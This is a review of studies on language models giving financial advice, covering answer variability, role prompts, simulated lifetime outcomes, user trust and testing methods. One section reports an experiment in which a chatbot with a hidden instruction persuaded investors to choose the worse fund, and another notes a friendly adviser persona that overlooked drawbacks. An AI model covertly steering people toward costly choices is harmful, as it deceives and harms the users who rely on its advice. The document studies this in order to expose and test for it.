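Similarity is the number of brands that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. The table compares sets for different buyers with sets for the same buyer, which differ only through random variation between repeats.

| Model | Same buyer | Different buyers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
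| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 0.47 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high reasoning | 0.51 | 0.34 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 0.42 | 0.22 | −0.20 |

If every set contained ten brands, two sets from GPT-5.4 mini with high reasoning would share about 6.7 brands for the same buyer and 5.1 for different buyers. Changing the buyer's description therefore replaced one or two brands in ten, in addition to the roughly three that differed even when the buyer stayed the same. This probably understates the buyer's effect somewhat, because each set combined five runs in the same-buyer comparison and ten in the different-buyer comparison, and sets that combine more runs usually overlap more.

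Changing the buyer affected which mid-market brands were recommended more than which category leaders were. One minus the similarity between different buyers' lists was 0.20 to 0.29 for category leaders, so most of them stayed, and 0.39 to 0.75 for mid-market brands. Jack and colleagues describe the highest figure as a swap of up to 75% of the recommended set, but two lists of ten brands with that score would still share four. They also did not subtract the variation between repeated runs from these figures, so some of the mid-market brands would have changed even for the same buyer.

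The filings study found a similar pattern for smaller companies. If it also holds for investment ideas, a model could recommend Apple and Microsoft to a saver however she describes herself, while the smaller companies it recommends change with her description or from one request to the next.

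## What real users ask and how they respond

Researchers write most of the prompts in experiments on advice, and they usually state the client's age, wealth and risk tolerance. Ordinary users give much less detail. Choukhmane and colleagues collected requests from 952 US adults, recruited online to roughly match the population in age, gender and income. The participants asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. They described their finances in an average of 43 words, and only about a third gave a dollar amount. In a keyword count, 40% of the requests for investment advice mentioned attitudes to risk. Vereckey's article from the MIT Sloan business school, *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, includes a typical request, which asks only where to invest $50 now and $25 a month after that.

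When a request leaves out the client's risk tolerance, the model has to assume one. Its default leaning, or a role in the system prompt, may therefore affect answers to real requests more than answers to researchers' detailed profiles, although none of the role experiments compared the two. GPT-5.2 also raised topics that users had left out. In the survey, 84% of its answers discussed keeping cash available, usually as an emergency fund, while 6% of the requests did.

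### A lifetime of advice

To see where such advice would lead, Choukhmane and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who follow it every year from age 22. Each year, the program picks a request from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. The person then spends and invests as GPT-5.2 advises. Finally, the program draws that year's pay changes, job losses and market returns, which determine the person's finances a year later.

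In one example, a 26-year-old has $62,223 in after-tax income and $24,380 in savings. The program assigns her a request from someone who wants to go out more without sacrificing savings. The advice amounts to spending $44,378 and putting $12,445 in a broad stock fund and $5,400 in bonds and cash.

The results were mostly favourable. The real respondents' average share in stocks was around 30%, and a third of them held none. Nearly all the simulated people came to own stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and their average share was about 65%, declining after age 45. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while almost every simulated person had more than that by age 30. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. Much of the improvement comes from following the advice year after year, because a single round raised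 the respondents' average stock share by only about 5 percentage points.

The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. After a job loss, simulated income fell by about half, and the model recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion even when the person had ample savings. It also rarely told people to rebalance by selling some stocks after a rise, or buying some after a fall, to return stocks to their intended share of the portfolio.

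Choukhmane and colleagues also calculated which preferences would come closest to justifying the advice in a standard economic model. The implied risk aversion was 5.3, an ordinary value. The implied discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's, was 1.034. Economists usually assume a value slightly below 1, so the advice suits someone unusually willing to postpone spending. The language model may recommend extra saving because people tend to save less than they plan to.

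A more detailed prompt helped with some of these problems. It stated the person's full finances, gave assumptions about returns, taxes and state pensions, and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in portfolio theory. Recommended spending fell less after a job loss, and the implied discount factor dropped to 0.99, but rebalancing did not improve. Adding only the financial details to people's own requests had changed little. The benefit therefore came from the assumptions, the role or the rest of the wording, but these were changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

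The simulation estimates what would happen to people who followed the advice exactly. Real users can ignore an answer, ask a follow-up question or sell everything after a crash. The wealth figures also depend on the assumed wages and returns. The method is more reliable for comparing different people's requests than for predicting their wealth, because every simulated group can face the same job losses and markets.

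### Gaps between groups of users

Choukhmane and colleagues used this method to compare requests from different groups. The table gives the difference in average wealth at age 60 and its main source.

| Requests from | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | 2.9 points less in stocks |
| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions | People who got all five right | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | 1.6 points less in stocks |
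| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | 4.3% less saving |

Lower average wealth doesn't necessarily mean worse advice, since holding fewer stocks also means less risk. Under the earlier assumptions, for a client with $50,000 and a risk aversion of 3, a stock share 3 percentage points off the best one is only as bad as losing about $2 a year for certain. The saving gap is harder to dismiss, because nothing suggests that people new to AI need less money later in life.

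To find out why men and women received different advice, the researchers took the 83% of requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The model's recommended share in diversified stocks in a single year was 0.96 points lower when a woman had written the request, regardless of the label. The female label lowered the share by 0.54 points compared with the male label. About two-thirds of the combined 1.50-point gap therefore came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third from the model's response to the label. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.15, so the label could account for about a fifth to a half of the gap.

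Vereckey applies the two-thirds figure to the wealth gap, but the paper does not. The wealth simulation used people's original requests, most of which did not state a gender, and added up the effects of decades of advice. The label experiment measured the response to an explicit statement in a single year. Stating a race had no detectable effect, though names or dialect might have one.

Most of the gender difference came from wording, which is not necessarily a problem. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women more about debt and safe savings products. A lower stock share respects a woman's wishes if she asks about safe products because she wants them, but if they are the only ones she knows, a good adviser would explain the alternatives.

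### Whether people recognise good advice

A user who can tell good advice from bad has some protection against a poor answer. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* tested this in late 2024 with 64 people at a university, 60 of whom gave usable data. Each participant read a short story about an invented investor, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends, and answered the AI adviser's questions as that investor. A financial expert had helped define three preferences for each investor, and the researchers counted how many the adviser identified.

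On average, the model advisers identified 70% of investors' preferences and a human expert identified 85%, while guessing would give 50%. The models matched the expert for an investor who wanted growth (78%) and came close for a cautious investor (82% against 89%). For a risk-taking investor who wanted undervalued companies, they identified 53%, against the expert's 89%. Some participants confused the types of stock, and the model sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had stated. The expert's figures come from only nine conversations.

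Participants then discussed four stocks with the adviser and ranked them by how much they would like to invest in each. The researchers compared each ranking with the expert's using Spearman's correlation. For four stocks without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 10

where d is the difference between the participant's rank and the expert's rank for a stock. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and swapping only the top two stocks gives 0.8.

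| Adviser | All participants | Most preferences identified | Half or fewer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the investor | 0.11 | – | – |
| Knows the preferences it recorded | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Same, with an extroverted personality | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Same, with a conscientious personality | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

The researchers conclude that an adviser with the wrong preferences steers people towards unsuitable stocks. But the negative figures could also come from participants who misunderstood the story. Such participants would give the adviser wrong answers and rank the stocks badly even if the advice had no influence.

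People said they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.5 out of 7) than the conscientious one (4.9). They reported more emotional trust in the extroverted adviser only when both advisers had identified most of the preferences (5.2 against 4.7), and overall satisfaction did not differ significantly. The paper reports no significance test for the difference in ranking quality between the two personalities, so the claim that people trusted the worse adviser is only weakly supported.

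There is better evidence that trust did not rise with the quality of the advice. When the adviser had identified most of an investor's preferences, participants ranked the stocks significantly better than with the adviser that had no information, but they rated the two about equally for trust and for understanding their needs. With about 30 people in each comparison, the study could have missed a moderate difference in these ratings.

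The personality prompts also changed several traits at once. The extroverted adviser was meant to be low in conscientiousness, and the conscientious one high in neuroticism, so any difference in quality may have little to do with extroversion. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and, as the researchers read the conversations, overlooked serious drawbacks. A company that chooses a personality for its friendly tone could also change which facts a client hears.

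All these advisers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that is several generations old. Current models probably identify preferences better, but that would not make people any better at judging the advice they receive.

### Seeing several answers to one question

Showing users several answers to the same question could reveal variation that a single answer hides. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman showed 19 people at a university one GPT-4 answer to a question and, separately, sets of ten answers to the same question. Seeing ten answers had no statistically significant effect on how much people trusted the model. But a study this small could miss a large effect, and the interviews suggest that people reacted in opposite ways.

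The answers to a logic puzzle contradicted one another, and one participant concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. The main answer to a question about planets was always the same, and another participant said they would no longer bother to check it elsewhere. Only four people received an advice question, which was about work-life balance. One of them trusted the model more after seeing ten answers, because they could always find something in them to approve of. A saver with the same attitude who saw recommendations to hold 30%, 40% and 55% in stocks might pick the one she already preferred and overlook the model's uncertainty.

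Larger effects appeared in *One vs. Many* (2024), where people read several AI-generated passages that could contain errors. Inconsistent passages made the model seem less capable but improved readers' understanding, most when there were two passages. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) studied contradictions within a single answer. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), that study found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while contradictions and sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones.

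These experiments used questions with known answers. When a user asks what share of a portfolio to hold in stocks, disagreement between answers can be a sign that the model's recommendation isn't stable, but agreement doesn't show that the recommendation is good.

### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has an undisclosed goal. Their online experiment included 3,700 participants, 2,300 of them investors. Each investor first decided how much of 100 units of income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

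Both funds tracked the same index, so the final value was proportional to

(amount invested − purchase charge) × (1 − final fee)

With 50 units, A gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 and B gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.7, so A is better. With 100 units, B is better, at 91.2 to A's 89.2. The two are equal at about 67 units. Market returns multiply both results by the same number, so they don't change which fund is better. Unlike most investment advice, a recommendation here can be clearly wrong when it is given.

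The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini and had a secret instruction to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. The instruction contained no arguments or sales tactics. In other groups, human advisers earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with each adviser.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
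|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Lay person | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot moved people further than lay advisers did in both directions. Its comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors received advice from professionals, and the difference was not statistically significant when the chatbot and the professionals both promoted the worse fund.

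When the researchers asked the model neutrally, it chose the better fund in 99% of 1,000 trials, so the bad advice came from the instruction. This is clearer evidence that a prompt can make advice worse than the short seller's lower scores, which may sometimes have been more accurate than the baseline analyst's. But the prompt gave the chatbot an explicit sales goal, so the result doesn't show that a job title alone would have the same effect.

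Telling investors about a conflict of interest did not help. In the bank version, they knew that another participant, representing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on their choice. They did not know which fund would trigger it, so a more specific warning might have worked better.

Promoting the worse fund swayed even investors who tended to choose well alone. Among those for whom B was better, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted A. Some of the 88% may have just looked for the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for them. Users of the neutrally presented chatbot still rated their satisfaction 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

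The stakes were very low. At the experiment's average returns, choosing the worse fund cost an investor about 3 pence with 50 units and 6 pence with 100. People might check a recommendation more carefully when their pension depends on it. But real fees are often harder to compare than the two in the experiment, and a small difference in fees can become expensive over 30 years.

### One answer and no view of the prompt

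The woman in the opening example could compare two chatbots, but a user normally sees one answer from one chatbot and may not see its system prompt. If the answer recommends 26% in stocks, that figure may reflect the model's judgement of the user's circumstances, an assigned risk manager role, or chance.

Asking again in a new conversation would show her how much the answer varies by chance, but not how the role affects it, because the same system prompt precedes every answer. Ten recommendations close to 26% could look like a firm judgement even if the role had produced all of them. Trying another company's chatbot would not isolate the role's effect either, since the model and the system prompt may both differ.

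*Position is Power* (2025), a study of demographic bias, likewise found that system prompts can introduce bias and that their opacity makes the bias hard to trace. Greubel and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, but that this disclosure doesn't reveal what goal the AI's recommendations serve. Unlike the company, customers usually can't remove the role from the system prompt and compare the answers.

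## How to test a model used as an adviser

A company that tests its own chatbot as an adviser should report separately how much the advice varies when the same prompt is repeated, when the adviser's role changes, and when facts about the client change. A single consistency score would not distinguish between these.

### Planning the comparison

The tester starts with a fixed set of clients, and the prompt states each client's age, savings, goals, time horizon and risk tolerance in full. Every role must also see the same evidence. If the model can search for documents, the tester should save what it finds and give all roles the same text. Asaad and colleagues confirmed that the roles had the same text by comparing the labels of the passages each one received. When the roles searched separately, the typical overlap between their passages was 0.66, where 1 means identical sets.

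The tester then changes one feature at a time and writes down the expected effect before seeing any answers, because almost any change in the advice can look like sensible personalisation afterwards. For the woman with $50,000 in savings, the plan might look like this.

| Change in the prompt | Expected effect on her stock share |
|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | Only repeat noise |
| Rewording or a new order of the facts | None beyond repeat noise |
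| Adviser's title, with the task fixed | None beyond repeat noise |
| Her gender, with her finances stated | None beyond repeat noise |
| Her risk aversion, from 3 to 6 | Falls by half |
| She needs the money for rent next year | Falls sharply |

Some of these expectations are judgements. If a company wants its risk manager to be more cautious than its other advisers, it should say so in the plan and justify it. It should also test the title and the detailed instructions separately, since prompts that set strong goals usually include both.

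The tester should run each prompt several times, each in a new conversation. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't replace repeated runs, because some variation remains and, as *Same Person, Different Advice* points out, some providers may not apply the setting to reasoning models. The tester should also alternate between roles. If all the risk manager's answers come from Monday and all the growth investor's from Friday, an update to the model in between could look like an effect of the role.

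### Separating the role effect from repeat noise

A simple model splits each recommendation into parts:

y(i, r, k) = m + a(i) + b(r) + c(i, r) + e(i, r, k)

Here y is the stock share that client i receives under role r on the k-th attempt, and m is the overall average. The case term a(i) is the client's difference from that average, and b(r) is the role's average effect. The case-by-role term c(i, r) is the extra effect a role has on one client, and e is random variation between repeated attempts. Asaad and colleagues collected one answer per filing and role, so their regression can't separate c from e.

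Suppose one client gets 60% in stocks from the growth investor and 48% from the risk manager, and repeated answers within a role have a standard deviation of 6 points. With n answers per role, the standard error of the gap is

6 × √(2 / n)

When two roles average 60% and 48%, the gap between them is 12 points. With one answer per role, the standard error of the gap is 8.5 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 29, so the roles may not differ at all. With twenty answers per role and the same averages, the standard error is 1.9 points and the interval runs from about 8 to 16.

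Twenty repeats are a good way to study one client, but a poor way to estimate a role's average effect over many. Suppose the true gap averages 12 points but varies between clients with a standard deviation of 8. For N clients, the standard error of the average gap is

√((8² + 2 × 6² / n) / N)

The table shows three ways to spend 200 requests.

| Clients | Answers per role | Standard error of the average gap |
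|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 2 | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 1.2 points |

One answer per role gives the most precise average, but a second is needed to measure how much of the variation between clients is noise, and it reduces precision only slightly. If the measured gaps for the 50 clients have a variance of 100, noise between repeated answers accounts for 2 × 6² / 2 = 36 of it. The remaining 64 is real variation, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the real gaps follow a bell curve, the risk manager would recommend more stocks than the growth investor to about 7% of clients, despite recommending 12 points less on average.

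The largest gap between roles can overstate their effect because answers also vary within a single role. If a tester tries nine roles once each, and repeated answers in the same role have a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest answers will differ by about 18 points on average even if the roles have no effect. For a fair comparison, the tester can ask nine times in a single role and measure the gap between the highest and lowest answers.

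The tester can measure responsiveness without knowing the expected return. Under the formula for the stock share, doubling the client's risk aversion should halve her share whatever the return is, unless the formula puts the original share above 100%. Suppose the average over both roles falls from 54% to 40%. That is a fall of 14 points where the formula requires 27, so responsiveness is 52%. The full results would then be 6 points of repeat noise, a role effect of 12 points and a responsiveness of 52%. Changing the adviser's title would shift the recommended share almost as much as doubling the client's risk aversion, which makes this a poor adviser even though neither recommendation looks absurd.

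For returning clients, *Same Person, Different Advice* also recommends reporting the swing relative to how much the advice differs across clients. The main audit and its checks took 47,264 requests and cost about $98, so expense is a weak reason not to test. The paper provides the method without a fixed test set, because a company could tune a model to pass a known test without improving its advice. It suggests that companies use their own returning clients instead.

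### What existing tests leave out

The main experiments on financial advice each cover part of this plan. *Same Person, Different Advice* and the conjoint experiment on GPT 5.5, Gemini and Claude repeated prompts and varied facts about the client, but did not compare professional roles. Choukhmane and colleagues changed the role only together with other parts of the prompt. Asaad and colleagues varied the role but did not repeat prompts, and their main output was a score for a company rather than a portfolio for a client.

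None of these four studies therefore measures all three things: how much the advice varies when the same prompt is repeated, how much it changes when only the role changes, and how it responds to differences between clients. The usual test, which varies the client and checks that the advice changes sensibly, would not reveal a role effect because the model's role stays the same.

### When a small shift changes the verdict

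Many systems turn a score into a recommendation, which can make a small effect from a role prompt look large or hide it. Suppose a bank scores shares from −1 to +1 and recommends selling below −0.20, buying above +0.20, and holding in between. A role prompt that lowers every score by 0.10 moves a share from −0.15 to −0.25, which changes "hold" to "sell". The same prompt moves another share from +0.10 to 0, and the recommendation remains "hold".

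The number of changed verdicts depends as much on the chosen cases as on the model, because a small shift in scores changes only the verdicts of cases close to a cut-off. If the scores are spread evenly from −1 to +1, a downward shift of 0.10 changes 10% of the verdicts, half from buy to hold and half from hold to sell. If most scores lie near zero, the same shift changes hardly any.

The same share's score can vary between runs and fall on either side of the cut-off. If repeated scores for the first share have a standard deviation of 0.10, the bank recommends selling it 31% of the time without the role and 69% of the time with it. A single run with the role and one without could easily show no difference, or even a difference in the opposite direction.

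In the filings study, the model chose the buy, hold or sell label itself, and the instructions gave no score cut-offs. For the same Coca-Cola report, personalised scores of +0.30, +0.10 and −0.70 came with buy, hold and sell labels. A tester who has only the labels can't tell whether a role changed the score or the model's cut-off for "buy". It is better to collect both scores and labels, and to apply fixed cut-offs outside the model.

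### Logical checks that need no correct answer

Advice about stocks depends on forecasts, and a tester can check whether related forecasts follow the laws of probability before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a 65% chance that stocks will beat a savings account over the next ten years and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance that they won't. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong.

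Such a contradiction can cost money. Someone who trusted both figures would pay 65 cents for a ticket worth $1 if stocks win and 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they don't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer spends $1.10 to receive $1. Andrews builds on the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that probabilities rule out every guaranteed loss of this kind if and only if they obey the laws of probability.

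*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into ten checks. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. If one event implies another, the first can't be more probable than the second. The probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both.

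They score a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the score is

violation = −2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

The score is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to 10 points away from 100%, but they score 0.057 because the same error counts more near certainty.

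OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 52% to 58% of the pairs of an event and its opposite, depending on the set of questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores on two simple checks for most of the models it tested, but those checks compared possible outcomes of the same event, while Paleka and colleagues asked every question separately. Asking separately is closer to what happens when a client returns a week later with a related question.

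Passing the checks is only a rough sign of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared models' violations of the checks with their Brier scores, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Across models, the conditional-probability check was closely related to accuracy, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. The positive correlations may also arise because better models do better on both measures. A model can pass the simplest checks by answering 50% to every question, without any information about the events.

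Removing contradictions from a model's forecasts doesn't reliably improve them. When Paleka and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, its forecasts did better on the consistency checks they had targeted, but didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

A newer method does improve both. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 search the news and forecast a question along with a group of logically related ones. They trained a smaller model to revise the probabilities together, using all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them. The table compares this method with three alternatives on questions from after the training period. Negative figures are improvements.

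| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 100% | Change in violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest mathematical correction | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning behind the forecasts from their trained model, its improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from judging which forecast was better supported, which a model can't do from the probabilities alone.

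Portfolio choices allow similar checks. Suppose one security pays $1 if the stock market rises and another pays $1 if it falls. With $10 to spend, a model buys 8 of the first at 25 cents and 16 of the second at 50 cents. When the prices are swapped, it buys 16 of the first and 8 of the second. Each time, the other portfolio would have cost only $8. Whichever portfolio the model prefers, it once passed that one up at $8 and spent $10 on the other. No fixed beliefs and preferences can explain both choices, provided more money is better. Andrews describes tests for such contradictions across many prices.

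Andrews advises testers to keep one role within each set of questions, because it isn't clear that different roles should hold the same beliefs. That is sensible when the model plays different investors. But an adviser's job title doesn't change the odds that stocks will rise, so a tester can run the checks within each role and then compare the forecasts between roles. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" made choices substantially less consistent. A role could do this without changing the average recommendation, so the checks within each role matter too.

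### Training a model to be consistent

A company that finds a role effect might try to train it away. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, points out that current objectives mostly score each answer alone, while consistency is a relation between answers. One of its proposals is to add a weighted penalty for contradictions to the usual training objective.

In December 2025, Prabhune and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to give equally informative answers to male and female versions of the same question. They used real questions about jobs and investments. They measured information by entropy, calculated from how often each symbol appears in the text of an answer. The reward rose with the entropy of the answers and fell as the gap between the two versions grew.

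For investment questions, average entropy was 4.35 for the male versions and 4.56 for the female versions before training, and 4.45 and 4.48 afterwards. The gap narrowed, but it was not statistically significant to begin with (p = 0.16), and neither was the gap for job questions (p = 0.07). Of the 26 investment questions in the results, one showed a significant difference before training and two did afterwards, which is about what chance would produce. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the training fixed a real inconsistency.

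Entropy also can't detect a change in the advice. "Put 80% in stocks and 20% in bonds" and "Put 20% in stocks and 80% in bonds" contain the same characters, so a reward based on entropy would score them as perfectly consistent. A reward for consistent advice would have to compare the recommendations.

There is better evidence that training can make models ignore irrelevant cues. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash's own responses to train it to behave the same with and without such cues. This made it less likely to adopt a user's beliefs just to agree. An adviser model could similarly be trained to give the same neutral score with and without the short-seller role.

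Consistency training may also teach the model to ignore relevant cues. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that the training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues are relevant. An adviser trained only on pairs that should get the same answer could learn to ignore everything about the client. The training also needs pairs that should get different answers, such as a client who can bear a large loss and one who can't, and the company should measure responsiveness again afterwards. A warning in the prompt that clients' answers are unreliable had a similar flaw, since it weakened the model's response to deliberate changes as much as to mistakes.

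Training can also make errors uniform. Suppose the best share for a client with $50,000 and a risk aversion of 3 is 51%. Half of the possible wordings get her that figure, and the other half get her 71%. By the earlier calculation, the variation costs her the equivalent of $49 a year on average. Training that rewards only agreement would give the same reward if every wording got her 51%, 61% or 71%, although the equivalent yearly cost to her would be zero at 51%, $24 at 61% and $97 at 71%. If every wording got her 71%, the model would be perfectly consistent, but its advice would cost her twice as much as before. The error would also affect every similar client in the same direction.

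Developers can reward a model for accuracy where outcomes are known. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained small models on about 50,000 questions about news events, with rewards based on what happened. The models' forecasts also became more consistent, although the reward did not measure consistency. This method works for forecasts, but no outcome shows how much risk a client should take.

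### What suitability rules cover

Suitability rules focus on what an adviser knows about the client. *Same Person, Different Advice* summarises them as requiring advisers to collect reliable information and check that it is consistent, a duty set out in guidelines from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. In the US, guidance on automated advice from the Securities and Exchange Commission and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, stresses questionnaire design. Britain's rules, which grew out of EU law, likewise require firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that a personal recommendation suits the client.

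These rules suit a system that applies a fixed formula to questionnaire answers. The same answers always produce the same portfolio, so checking the questionnaire and the formula covers most possible errors. A company that uses a language model could have an excellent questionnaire and still recommend that the same client hold 60% in stocks under one system prompt and 48% under another.

The audit proposes that a suitability assessment should report how much the recommendation would change if the client answered the risk question again. It does not claim that current rules require this. The proposed check would miss the role effect, because the client's answer changes while the adviser's role stays fixed. A regulator that wanted to cover both effects would also have to ask for a comparison between roles.

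More than one portfolio can also usually suit the same client. If both 48% and 60% are suitable, neither recommendation breaks the rule. An examiner who reviews one client file at a time would miss the difference, because finding it requires comparing the two recommendations.
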